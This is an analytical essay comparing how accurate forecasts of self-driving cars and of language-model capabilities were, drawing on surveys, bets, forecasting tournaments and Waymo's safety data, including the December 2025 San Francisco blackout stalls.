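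The wording of the question also affected forecasts more than it should have. In Grace's 2016 survey, the median forecast for when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2061. When Grace asked about every occupation instead, it was 2138. Because the answers shifted by 77 years with the phrasing, they are weak evidence of when this will happen, and they suggest that few respondents had thought hard about it.

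Some well-known researchers later said they were surprised. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, told a Senate committee in 2023 that he and many others had not expected the leap made by systems like ChatGPT. Statements made afterwards are weaker evidence than registered forecasts, but these are consistent with the surveys.

### Forecasts for 2025

By the end of 2024, after several years of surprises, some forecasters had adjusted their expectations. The newsletter AI Digest asked its readers and followers to predict the state of AI at the end of 2025, and 421 people replied. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared their median forecasts with the results.

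| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks (human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
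| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% |

SWE-bench Verified is the clearest case of a benchmark where scores rose less than forecasters expected. Many forecasters reasoned that laboratories were working hard to improve that score, and that scores tend to climb quickly once they leave the bottom of the range. Epoch AI found both arguments sensible and could not fully explain why the forecasts were too high. In its own tests, 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one model, so a single model would have had to solve as many problems as all the models combined to reach the forecast.

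The FrontierMath forecast was less impressive than it looks, because its nearly perfect median of 40% came from two errors that partly cancelled out. In December 2024, while the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had scored 24%, when the previous best was 2%. That score already exceeded the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who had answered before the announcement, according to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*. Their forecast ended up about 30 points too low, while the forecast of those who answered afterwards was about ten points too high. The later group may have started from an inflated number, since the best score Epoch AI itself measured for o3 was about 19%.

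The forecasters underestimated scores on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, by 20 points. Some expected the tasks to be hard without checking how fast scores on similar tests had been rising. Others thought the laboratories would be reluctant to publish high scores for fear of scrutiny.

Participants could also give 80% credible intervals. For SWE-bench Verified, 87% of the intervals contained the result, so they were slightly too wide overall. For Cybench, 70% did, and for company revenue only 58%. The revenue forecasts missed partly because the survey supplied an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. But Epoch AI calculated that even from the correct figure, about $6.4 billion, the threefold growth assumed by the bolder forecasters would have given only $19.2 billion. Revenue grew 4.8-fold.

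These forecasters were unusually bullish. Half of them expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, yet their forecasts were too low on four of the five benchmarks, though only slightly on two. Those who expected such machines sooner were no more accurate than the rest. Still, the survey shows that bullish forecasters can be well calibrated over a single year, and that expecting fast progress doesn't always lead to forecasts that are too high.

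Some forecasts about language systems were very optimistic. *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of graded forecasts, includes Musk's forecast that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. The grader marked it mostly false but noted that AI's uneven abilities make the question hard to judge.

### Where the tested abilities stand in 2026

The MATH benchmark is now too easy to separate the best systems. At the 2025 Olympiad, every AI system with a gold-level score failed the sixth and hardest problem. At the 2026 Olympiad, several systems scored a perfect 42.

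Cotra, who came third among the 421 people in the AI Digest survey, made ten new forecasts in January 2026 of what AI would be able to do by the end of the year. She thought five of the tasks were about 80% likely and gave the other five, which were harder, a 20% chance. In August she scored the forecasts early, with help from two AI models, in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), and judged that overall AI was reaching such milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted.

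Progress in mathematics exceeded her forecasts the most. She had given a 20% chance that an AI would write, from scratch, a paper good enough for a top journal in mathematics or theoretical computer science. By August, AI agents had found proofs or counterexamples, confirmed by computer proof checkers, for more than a dozen open research questions. Several people told her that the agents could not yet explain their work well enough to write the paper unaided, but she considered her forecast essentially exceeded. Researchers in Grace's 2016 survey had expected AI to prove theorems good enough for such journals in 2066, and those in the 2022 survey expected it in 2037.

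Progress on games was also somewhat faster than predicted. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 finished *Pokémon Red* in May after months of play. In June, the company's newer model Fable finished *Pokémon FireRed* in about 50 hours, which Cotra thinks is close to what a typical ten-year-old would need.

Cotra had given an 80% chance that an AI would plan a children's birthday party for about 20 guests, from the invitations to the cake. In August she could find no documented case, although AI seemed able to do each part. No AI had organised a 100-guest wedding from start to finish either, which she had given a 20% chance. She expected weaknesses in reliability and judgement to hurt most on a project of that size.

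## Is the contrast real, or did different people forecast different things?

The driving forecasts that people remember came mostly from companies with cars or shares to sell, and mostly gave dates for deployment. The language forecasts came mostly from researchers and contest entrants, and mostly predicted test scores, which measure capability. Perhaps companies overpromise whatever they sell, and perhaps people tend to expect any product to spread sooner than it does. If so, the contrast would have little to do with cars or language.

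One way to check is to look at driving forecasts by people who had nothing to gain from an early date. Another is to see whether people who forecast both self-driving and language models erred in opposite directions on the two.

### Driving forecasts from people with nothing to sell

Early in 2016 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, bet that people in ten American cities would be able to hail self-driving cars by July 2023. He offered even odds and made about a dozen similar bets, because almost everyone he asked thought 50% was too high. Three of those people worked on self-driving cars and told him it seemed crazy.

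Christiano's own probability was 60% in April 2016. He lowered it to 50–60% by mid-2017 and to under 50% by 2018, and he lost the bet in July 2023. By then only Phoenix clearly counted, because riders in the few other cities where Waymo and Cruise carried passengers had to get off a waiting list first.

Waymo did not reach ten cities until 24 February 2026, when it launched in Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando, according to Associated Press' *Waymo's robotaxis now being dispatched in 10 major U.S. markets* (2026). TechCentral.ie's *Waymo robot taxis now running in 10 US cities* (2026) lists the other six as Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Miami, Atlanta and Austin. Christiano's forecast was about 2.6 years too early.

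That date favors Christiano because it counts cities that weren't yet open to everyone. According to Waymo's *Ready to Ride* (2026), the company invited the first riders in the four new cities from the tens of thousands who had downloaded its app. Dallas opened to everyone only in August 2026, according to Waymo, and three more areas did in October. Denver launched only in September. Without those five, Waymo's 14 areas come down to nine, so the tenth fully open area can't have come before August, at least three years after Christiano's deadline.

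Looking back, Christiano thought he should have said 30–40% in 2016, and that 10% would have been about as unreasonable as his 60%. Under Brier's rule, the 60% scores 0.72 and a 30% forecast would have scored 0.18. In July 2023 he made a new forecast, in which his median date for ten of the 50 largest American cities was early 2026, two and a half years away. Waymo reached its tenth area about a month after that date. Orlando is slightly too small to be among the 50 largest, so the strict count was one short, but Denver and San Diego had made up the difference by September.

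A dozen bets can't show how common these doubts were, especially since Christiano was looking for people who disagreed with him. Still, the doubts he met are hard to reconcile with the published record, in which the median researcher of 2016 expected driverless cars on the market by 2022. This may be partly because a single service in Phoenix could satisfy the published forecasts, while the bet required ten cities. I also suspect that the published record underrepresents doubters, since people who doubt that something will happen soon seldom write papers giving a date for it.

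Rodney Brooks was more sceptical than Christiano. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about cars, robots and spaceflight, and he has scored them himself every year since. He has founded robot companies but had no self-driving service to promote. Most of his dates take the form "no earlier than", so scoring them can show that he was too pessimistic but hardly ever that he was too optimistic. For example, if he says that something will happen no earlier than 2028, he is wrong if it happens in 2027 and right if it happens in 2028, in 2050 or never.

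| Brooks's 2018 prediction | No earlier than | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in one major US city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | 2021 | Waymo opened to the public around Phoenix in October 2020. Brooks does not count it |
| Such taxis in ten major cities, using cars that people also drive themselves | 2025 | Waymo reached ten areas in February 2026, but nobody drives its taxis at other times |
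| Such taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest cities | 2028 | Waymo serves about 14 areas |
| Driverless taxis in one major city, with free choice of pick-up and drop-off | 2032 | Waymo had something close to it in San Francisco by the end of 2024 |
| A freeway lane reserved for driverless cars | 2021 | None exists |
| A major city bans parking and human drivers from a sizeable area | 2027 (and by 2031) | None has |

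Most of these dates have held, though some held so easily that they are not very informative. Brooks says he was too optimistic about cities banning human drivers and about electric cars, which he expected to reach 30% of American car sales no earlier than 2027. They made up less than 8.5% in 2025.

Brooks has also changed his definitions. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he agreed in mid-2026 to count services like Waymo's towards the 50-city prediction even though remote staff can intervene, but not services with a safety worker in a front seat. This makes the 50-city prediction harder to defend, but he is still very likely to be right. If he applied the same rule to his prediction about taxis that let riders choose where they are picked up, he would have missed by about eight years.

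In the same post, Brooks wrote that he believed Waymo would reach ten cities by the end of 2026, but Waymo had announced ten five months before the post. This is a small sign of how quickly a careful observer can fall behind, though he may have been counting only the cities where anyone could ride.

### A crowd that changed its mind

Rahul Kapoor and John Paul MacDuffie of the Wharton School ran two forecasting tournaments about cars with the forecasting company Good Judgment. The one that ran from July 2017 to August 2018 drew nearly 1,600 people, who made almost 12,000 forecasts on 17 questions, eight of them about autonomous vehicles. Entrants competed on accuracy, which gave them no reason to favour early dates, though some may have worked in the industry or owned Tesla shares.

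In November 2017 the organisers asked whether Waymo would launch a driverless transport service open to the public before 1 July 2018. Kapoor, MacDuffie and Wilde describe the forecasts of 370 people in *Good Judgment “Disruptions from Vehicle Innovations” Challenge*. Their collective estimate started at around 75%, fell to 40% in early December and recovered to about 50% by the end of the year. In January it dropped to 25% and drifted down to 15%, where it stayed until the question resolved yes on 13 March 2018.

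Hardly anyone thought the probability was 15%. From January almost every forecaster was more than 80% sure either that Waymo would do it or that it wouldn't, and the doubters outnumbered the believers. The doubters cited legal liability, public mistrust and uncertainty about the technology. The believers pointed out that Waymo already had its permit and that news coverage of its trials in Arizona was increasing.

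The criteria were lenient. They counted rides for members of Waymo's Early Rider Program as a public service and allowed a Waymo employee in the car, as long as they weren't in the driver's seat. Few people would call that a driverless service open to the public, and Waymo didn't offer one that anybody could use until October 2020. By the written criteria, the crowd's final forecast of 15% was badly wrong, scoring 1.45 under Brier's rule, while its original 75% scored 0.13. If the question had meant what its title seemed to mean, it would have resolved no. The final forecast would then have been roughly right, scoring 0.05, and the original would have scored 1.13.

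On other driving questions, the crowd started out too optimistic. It first gave a 70% chance that General Motors would test a self-driving car in New York City by April 2018, but the company did not. It was about 70% confident that between one and three manufacturers would hold Californian permits for testing without a driver by July 2018, but none did. In mid-January it was 90% sure that California would receive fewer than ten reports of accidents involving autonomous vehicles in the first half of the year. The state received four that month and 26 over the six months.

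In the first tournament, in 2016, the crowd's errors about self-driving were too pessimistic. Kapoor and MacDuffie (2017), in *Good Judgment “Disruptions from Vehicle Innovations” Challenge*, report that for almost six weeks the crowd thought it unlikely that any state would pass a law allowing autonomous vehicles on its roads before the end of the year. California did so on 29 September. The crowd also expected Tesla to wait until 2017 to release software that let its cars take motorway exits, but Tesla released it on 21 September, ten days after Musk announced it. The crowd doubted that Google would announce public testing before 2017. It was right, but Google made the announcement less than four months later.

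None of these questions ran for a full year, so they can't show how the same people would have done with a five-year forecast. But taken together, they don't show a crowd swept along by company promises. Kapoor and colleagues judged that the crowd started out optimistic on six of the eight driving questions in the second tournament, and on most of those it grew more cautious as evidence came in. Executives also pushed back their dates, but rarely before those dates arrived.

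### One group of people, both kinds of forecast

In the same tournaments, the crowd forecast battery technology much better than car sales. In 2017 it gave about a 45% probability to the correct $15-wide band for that year's average cost of electric car batteries, which turned out to be $236 per kilowatt-hour. Nearly 90% of the early predictions were that Tesla would deliver more than 50,000 Model 3s by July 2018, but it delivered 28,386. The crowd expected Chevrolet to sell between 10,000 and 20,000 of its electric Bolts in the first half of 2018, but it sold 7,858. For Toyota's hydrogen car, the Mirai, the favourite range was 1,200 to 1,499, but the company sold or leased 743.

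That fits the idea that people overestimate deployment and judge technology better. But deployment can exceed forecasts when a government pushes hard enough. In 2016 the crowd lowered its estimate of the chance that Chinese electric car sales would reach 500,000 from 80% to 7%, partly because of a subsidy scandal. Sales reached 507,000.

Forecasts about AI were similarly mixed. Participants in Steinhardt's 2021 contest guessed far too low on MATH but too high on how well image classifiers would cope with deliberately altered pictures, which is closer to a test of reliability than of capability. In the 2022 persuasion tournament, the same people who underestimated AI's mathematics scores expected cheaper green hydrogen and more carbon capture than there turned out to be. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research, analyzed Metaculus's AI questions and also found that forecasters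 had underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated other indicators of progress.

I find this the best evidence that the contrast isn't just about who was forecasting, because within each of these groups, the same people with the same incentives made errors in both directions. It doesn't establish that forecasters were too pessimistic about capability and too optimistic about deployment. If that were the pattern, they should have overestimated how fast AI companies' revenue would grow, since revenue depends on people using and paying for the product. But the survey's revenue forecast for 2025 was among its worst misses, and it was too low by almost half.

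Grace's 2016 survey of AI researchers comes closest to a direct test, because it covered both driving and language. In her published summary, the researchers expected machines to write a high-school essay by 2026 and drive a truck by 2027, so they thought the two tasks were about equally far off. Alexander gives 2023 for the essay, apparently because he summarised the same answers differently. The essay forecast was therefore either right or three years too late, depending on which summary is used.

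The truck forecast has a year left to run. Grace defined an occupation as fully automatable when unaided machines could do it better and more cheaply than human workers, and she told respondents to think about feasibility, not adoption. The researchers could therefore be right in 2027 with hardly any driverless trucks on the road, because companies would still need to buy the trucks and regulators would still need to allow them.

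The same researchers' misses on laundry (too early) and Python programs (too late) separate physical from written work more clearly.

### Individuals and insiders

Brooks's 2018 list of predictions covered AI as well as cars. He expected stories in the popular press by 2020 that the era of deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, was over. He also predicted that researchers would agree on the "next big thing" beyond deep learning between 2023 and 2027. Brooks says that language models were that next big thing and that he was lucky with the date. But he also explains that they are built on the same sort of networks, with many more layers. That makes them a larger form of deep learning rather than the successor he predicted.

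Brooks forecast chatbots better than taxis with free choice of pick-up. He thought that before 2023 no laboratory would demonstrate a conversational agent that kept track of long-term context and didn't easily become repetitive, and he gave 2025 for products. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. If ChatGPT met that description, his date was a month too late for the demonstration and a little over two years too late for the product. It arguably didn't, since early versions forgot each conversation when the next one began, in which case he was closer still. Either way, his driving forecast was the more pessimistic one.

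Christiano fit the usual pattern, first too optimistic about self-driving taxis and then too pessimistic about language models. In early 2022 he gave an 8% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, though he had led work on language models at OpenAI until the year before. The forecast's Brier score is 1.69, about the same as that of the experts in the persuasion tournament. He thinks he has missed about equally often in each direction.

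Two other insiders with a commercial interest in AI made dated forecasts. In March 2021 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote that within five years computer programs would read legal documents and give medical advice. People were using chatbots for both by the spring of 2023, with plenty of mistakes, and both were routine when the five years ran out, so his forecast was, if anything, too cautious. Musk, who owns an AI company, expected smarter-than-human AI in 2025, which was much too early. Three forecasts can't establish how often insiders are right, and I chose them partly because they can be scored, but they do show that having a product to sell doesn't always lead people to forecast too early a date.

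Christiano noticed that the people he knew who worked on self-driving cars thought a 30% chance of self-driving cars in ten cities by 2023 was too high. In July 2023 he gave a 30% chance that within ten years AI would have as much economic effect as cheap simulations of any human expert, and the researchers he most respected thought that was too low. Engineers who worked on cars were lowering outsiders' expectations while their companies' executives raised them, whereas in AI the researchers themselves were the optimists. Nobody can score the 2033 forecast yet, but applying a standard discount for hype to both groups would be a mistake.

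### Both errors on one scale

A miss of three years means something different on a two-year forecast than on a fifty-year one. To compare them, divide the actual waiting time by the forecast waiting time:

error ratio = (date it happened − date of forecast) ÷ (date predicted − date of forecast)

The ratio is the actual wait divided by the predicted wait. A ratio of 1 means the forecast was exactly right, above 1 means it was too optimistic, and below 1 means it was too pessimistic. Ratios of 2 and 0.5 are errors of equal size, since one wait was twice as long as predicted and the other half as long. If the event hasn't happened yet, the time elapsed so far gives a minimum for the ratio.

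| Forecast | Forecast wait (years) | Actual wait (years) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, 2019: a million robotaxis | 1–2 | 7 or more | at least 4 |
| Median carmaker, 2016: driverless cars on the market, if only a car to buy counts | 4.5 | more than 10 | at least 2.3 |
| The same, if a taxi service in one area counts | 4.5 | about 4.5 | 1.0 |
| Christiano, 2016: taxis in ten cities | 7.25 | 9.9 | 1.4 |
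| Christiano, 2023: taxis in ten cities | 2.5 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| Brooks, 2018: taxis with free choice of pick-up | 14 or more | 6–7 | 0.5 or less |
| AI researchers, 2016: folding laundry | 5 | 7 or more | at least 1.4 |
| AI researchers, 2016: history essay | 7 or 10 | 7 | 1.0 or 0.7 |
| AI researchers, 2016: simple Python programs | 10 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Metaculus, 2022: Olympiad gold | 7 | 3 | 0.4 |
| Hypermind, 2021: half of MATH solved | 3.8 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
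| AI researchers, 2016: theorems fit for top journals | 50 | 10 | 0.2 |

Christiano's 2016 ratio is somewhat too low, which makes his forecast look slightly better than it was. He gave a 60% chance by July 2023, so his median date must have been somewhat earlier. The last row treats the proofs that AI agents found in 2026 as meeting the researchers' milestone.

The scale is biased toward making pessimism look worse. A fifty-year forecast made in 2016 can have a final ratio today only if the event came early. Those that will turn out too optimistic, or about right, are unresolved and so missing from the table. Only the shorter forecasts allow a fair comparison, because both kinds of error have had time to show, and there aren't many of them. Short forecast periods also inflate the ratios of forecasts that were too optimistic. Tesla's ratio would have been much lower if it had promised a million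 robotaxis for 2024, though the forecast would still have been wrong.

The choice of event matters even more. The median carmaker forecast from 2016 had the timing right if a taxi service around Phoenix counts as driverless cars on the market, and was wrong by a factor of more than two if it doesn't. I think the second reading is closer to what carmakers meant, because most of them were in the business of selling cars. But the wording of many forecasts also allows the first reading, which leaves hardly any error to explain.

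With those cautions, I think rather more than half of the contrast is real, and the evidence is stronger for language than for driving. Paid forecasters, superforecasters, academic researchers and at least one insider were all too pessimistic about language, with ratios mostly between 0.2 and 0.5. The optimism about driving is much weaker when the companies' forecasts are excluded. The independent forecasters here had driving ratios from about 0.5 to 1.4, and the Wharton crowd erred in both directions. Published researchers are an exception, because their dates for private cars were only a couple of years later than the industry's.

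The claim that everyone was too optimistic about self-driving cars applies mostly to companies, researchers who published dates, and the headlines that repeated both. Christiano's sceptical friends were about right on driving in 2016, but it is much harder to find a group whose expectations for language models in 2021 were about right.

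## Did rare and dangerous situations hold driving back?

Most minutes of driving are easy, and cars could handle them years before the public could ride in a driverless car. Around 2014 Andrej Karpathy, who later led Tesla's self-driving software, took a demonstration ride around Palo Alto in one of Google's cars. In an October 2025 interview he recalled that the drive was perfect and that he had thought the technology was very close. Google's project, by then called Waymo, did not open a driverless service to the public until 2020, and only around Phoenix.

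The usual explanation for the delay in self-driving is that rare and dangerous situations required most of the work. Part of this is arithmetic, since a very reliable car fails so rarely that measuring its failure rate takes a long time. The evidence is weaker for the engineering claim that the last failures are also the hardest to remove.

### How many miles it takes to show that a car is safe

Traffic crashes killed 32,719 people in the United States in 2013, over nearly 3 trillion miles of driving. That is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, or one every 92 million. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, calculated in *Driving to Safety* how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were no worse than human drivers. They began with the easiest case, a fleet that never kills anyone.

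Suppose the fleet is in truth exactly as deadly as human drivers, with a chance *F* of a death on each mile. The chance that it covers *n* miles without a death is (1 − *F*)ⁿ, which is almost exactly e^(−*Fn*) when *F* is tiny. To be 95% confident that the fleet is no worse than people, testers need a distance so long that a fleet this deadly would have only a 5% chance of a clean record:

e^(−*Fn*) = 0.05, so *n* = ln(1/0.05) ÷ *F* = 3.00 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

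A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would cover 21.9 million miles a year, so they would need about 12.5 years. Google had 55 cars at the time, and its fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously between 2009 and 2015. At that pace it would have needed more than a thousand years.

The required distance falls in proportion to how common the event is. Reported injuries are about 71 times as frequent as deaths, so an injury-free record needs to cover only 3.9 million miles, which the same hundred cars could drive in two months.

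| What the test has to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, if nothing goes wrong | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| The actual rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
| Rate 20% better than the human one, with an 80% chance of detecting it | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

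The lower rows are more realistic because real fleets have accidents. To estimate a rate to within 20%, testers must count about 96 of the events they are measuring, which takes far longer for deaths than for crashes.

The figure of 275 million miles is a minimum because it assumes no deaths. By the same method, a single death raises it to about 435 million. The human average also includes drunk drivers. Brookings' *The evolving safety and policy challenges of self-driving cars* includes an estimate by Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University that unimpaired drivers go perhaps 200 million miles between deaths. Showing that self-driving cars match them would take about 600 million miles without a death.

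People very rarely make driving errors that cause crashes. By RAND's figures, American drivers had one reported crash every 526,000 miles. But human drivers probably looked easy to beat because of a popular statistic, which Kalra and Paddock repeat, that human error causes more than 90% of crashes. People could easily conclude from it that a car without a human driver would avoid most crashes.

The need for statistical proof did not itself keep cars off the road. Waymo opened to the public in 2020, and from 2021 to 2024 its cars drove only about 50 million miles without a driver, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers. Instead of statistical proof, Waymo relied on a safety case, a structured argument from tests and simulations that the system poses no unreasonable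 risk. Kalra and Paddock had already concluded that no developer could prove safety by test driving before release, and that pilot services might be an essential step.

The calculation does help explain why demonstrations misled people. In 2010, Google's cars had driven stretches of up to 1,000 miles without a correction, which made the technology sound nearly finished. By the same formula, that record shows only that a car needs help less often than about once every 330 miles.

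### The long tail in numbers

An invented example shows why rare failures are hard to remove as well as hard to measure. Suppose drivers can meet 10 common kinds of awkward situation that each arise once per 1,000 miles, 1,000 uncommon kinds that each arise once per million miles, and 100,000 rare kinds that each arise once per billion miles. Engineers fix each kind as soon as a test car meets it, and the fix always works. When a car meets an unfixed kind, it injures someone one time in a hundred.

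| Test miles so far | Kinds never met | Injuries per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 101,000 | 1,090 |
| 1 million | 100,300 | 468 |
| 10 million | 99,000 | 99 |
| 100 million | 90,500 | 90 |
| 1 billion | 36,800 | 37 |

Progress looks excellent for the first 10 million miles. By then the engineers have fixed nearly all the common and uncommon problems, and the car goes about 10,000 miles between situations it can't handle. Someone who rode ten miles a day would see one about every three years. But the car still injures more people per mile than human drivers, who injure 77 per 100 million miles, and the next 90 million miles of testing hardly help. The car would match human drivers after about 260 million miles, far later than anyone extrapolating from the first three rows would have expected.

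The example makes the pessimistic assumption that a fix for one rare situation never helps with another. Software that generalises would do better, and engineers can use simulation to test it in situations no test car has encountered.

Real failures can look much like those in the example. In 2018 an Uber car in autonomous mode killed a woman who was pushing her bicycle across a road near Phoenix. According to Brookings, the software classified her first as an unknown object, then as a vehicle, then as a bicycle, and could not predict her path. Pedestrians and bicycles are common, but a person pushing a bicycle across a fast road is less common. The car's automatic braking was also switched off, so these errors were not the only cause.

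### Karpathy's nines

Engineers often count reliability in nines: 90% is one nine, 99% is two, and 99.9% is three. Karpathy argues that each additional nine takes about as much work as the last. A demonstration that works 90% of the time has only one, and he thinks Tesla added two or three more during his five years there and still needs others.

This gives a rough way to estimate the wait. Human drivers have almost exactly eight nines of reliability per mile, counting deaths as failures. Google's clean 1,000 miles in 2010 were evidence of about two and a half. At Tesla's pace, gaining the other five and a half would take 9 to 14 years, while the median published forecast was six. The estimate is loose because Karpathy did not define what his nines measured, and needing help from a supervisor is much less serious than killing someone. But even a loose estimate would have made the forecasts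 of the 2010s look too optimistic.

His rule may even be too optimistic. Reliability engineers often assume that the failure rate falls in proportion to *t*^(−β), where *t* is total miles tested and β measures how quickly the engineers learn. Each additional nine then requires multiplying total miles by 10^(1/β), which is 100 if β is 0.5 and over 2,000 if it is 0.3. Each nine would take the same time only if testing grew exponentially.

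*A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (Perrone, 2024) applies this model to deaths. With β at 0.5 and other illustrative values, Perrone, who runs a robotics company, calculates that it would take 4 trillion miles of driving to reach one death per 100 million miles, which is more than Americans drive in a year.

Waymo's results don't fit that estimate. Its published figures imply about three crashes causing serious injury or death in 271 million driverless miles, or one every 90 million. Three crashes are too few to give a precise rate, but the company has come close to Perrone's target with less than a ten-thousandth of the miles he estimated. Either its engineers learn much more per mile than he assumed, or they learn a great deal from sources other than road driving.

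### What the safety record can support

By June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver, just short of the RAND distance. At the 2013 death rate, human drivers would have killed about three people over that many miles. Even with no deaths, Waymo would therefore fall just short of 95% confidence that its cars have a lower death rate. Waymo publishes no separate comparison for deaths because it does not have enough miles.

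The evidence on injuries is much stronger. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. It also reports a 95% lower rate of crashes causing serious injury or death.

IIHS checked part of this record independently in *Rise of the machines*, which used crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Per mile, Waymo had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 68% fewer reportable crashes of any kind. The reduction in reportable crashes ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, but in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher. Waymo's cars also ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did.

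Some of the advantage comes from empty cars, which have no occupants to injure. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compared driverless crashes from several companies with a national sample of police-reported ones, counting only crashes with an injury, an airbag deployment or a towed vehicle. Someone was hurt in 66% of the human crashes and 28% of the driverless ones. About half of the driverless cars had no passengers, and among those with passengers the figure was 44%. Empty seats therefore account for about 42% of the apparent gap in severity. Waymo responds that airbags inflate whether or not anyone is on board, and that its airbag crashes are also down by 82%. That is a good answer, but it covers the number of serious crashes rather than who gets hurt in them.

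Jang also found that the share of crashes in which one car turns across another's path was less than half as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. In 2004, Levy and Murnane thought this left turn was beyond computers. The low share does not prove that driverless cars are good at the turn, because cars that avoid it, as Cruise's did, would also have few such crashes.

Waymo's comparison also leaves out freeways, and none of the cities in it gets much snow. It pools several years of changing software, and Bryan Reimer of MIT, whom Sataua interviewed, doubts how much the older miles can show about today's cars. The RAND formula has the same weakness. It assumes that the car stays the same for all 275 million miles, but testers who restarted the count with each new version would never finish.

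Still, these problems can't explain away a reduction as large as 80% or so, which outside researchers can reproduce. Waymo's cars now cause or suffer far fewer injuries on ordinary city streets than human drivers do. Their most troublesome failures in the past year have been of a different kind.

### When a whole fleet meets the same rare event

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and stationary Waymo cars blocked intersections during the blackout. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company had introduced requests for human confirmation out of caution when its fleet was smaller, and that these requests had worked in earlier, smaller outages.

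The requests began to overwhelm the remote staff at about 5 p.m., and Waymo suspended the service 55 minutes later. Waymo (2026) reported to California's utilities regulator that there were 829 cars in the affected area that day and 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo adds that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

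The San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market* (2026) describes more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, which must be a count of stops since there were only 829 cars. It also reports that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, that one ambulance was delayed 40 minutes, and that Waymo cars obstructed firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called the company's emergency line 31 times and once waited 53 minutes for an answer.

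None of this appears in Waymo's crash statistics, because a delayed ambulance is not a crash. The RAND formula doesn't fit these events well either, because it treats each mile as independent. That is roughly right for human drivers, since one person's confusion at a dark junction seldom spreads across the city. But Waymo's cars share software and remote staff, so the same event can stop hundreds of them at once. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) pointed out that some stalled robotaxis were also blocking others. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. If he is right, a fleet needs a kind of reliability that testing single cars will not measure.

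Roadworks are common, but they still caused trouble in 2026. In May Waymo paused its freeway rides after cars entered construction zones. It made changes and brought the rides back gradually from late July. On 5 November three of its cars drove into an active closure on a freeway near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. In a separate incident, a car tried to get around Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. Nobody was hurt, but the state barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. My invented example assumed that every fix works, but here the engineers knew about the problem and their fix still did not cover every form a closed lane can take.

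Remote staff let Waymo operate with this work unfinished. When the software recognises that it does not understand a scene, the car can stop and ask for help instead of resolving the situation itself, which usually turns a possible crash into a short delay. This requires a safe place to stop and enough staff to answer, and on 20 December Waymo had too few staff. Company representatives would not tell San Francisco's supervisors how many remote workers Waymo has per car, so outsiders can't judge how much of its reliability comes from the software. Brooks expects the rate of human intervention to decide whether robotaxis ever make money.

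Rare situations seem to have limited where driverless cars could go more than they delayed the first service. Waymo started in the suburbs of Phoenix and did not take passengers on Californian freeways until late 2025. Such situations mattered fairly little for forecasts about the first paying passenger, but they were probably enough to prevent most Lyft rides from being driverless by 2021, as one forecast had predicted.

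### Mistakes that people can check, retry or ignore

A wrong answer from a language model usually does much less harm than a driving mistake. The person who asked can notice the error, ask again or throw the answer away, whereas a car can't retry a left turn into traffic. Where a computer can check the result, retrying also makes high reliability easy to reach. A model that solves a problem on half of its attempts will solve it at least once in ten attempts 99.9% of the time, and each further tenfold cut in the failure rate takes only three or four more attempts.

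Repeated attempts help only if something can recognise the right answer, as computer proof checkers do in mathematics, and if the failures are partly random. A model that fails a problem every time gains nothing from a hundred attempts at it, which is why the distinction Rabanser and colleagues draw between accuracy and consistency matters.

Forecasters also held the two technologies to very different levels of reliability. When Google's Minerva solved half of the MATH problems in 2022, people rightly treated it as a breakthrough, but a car that completed only half of its journeys would be dangerous. The language forecasts were mostly about getting from no nines of reliability to one (90%), and the driving forecasts were about getting from three or four nines to something like eight.

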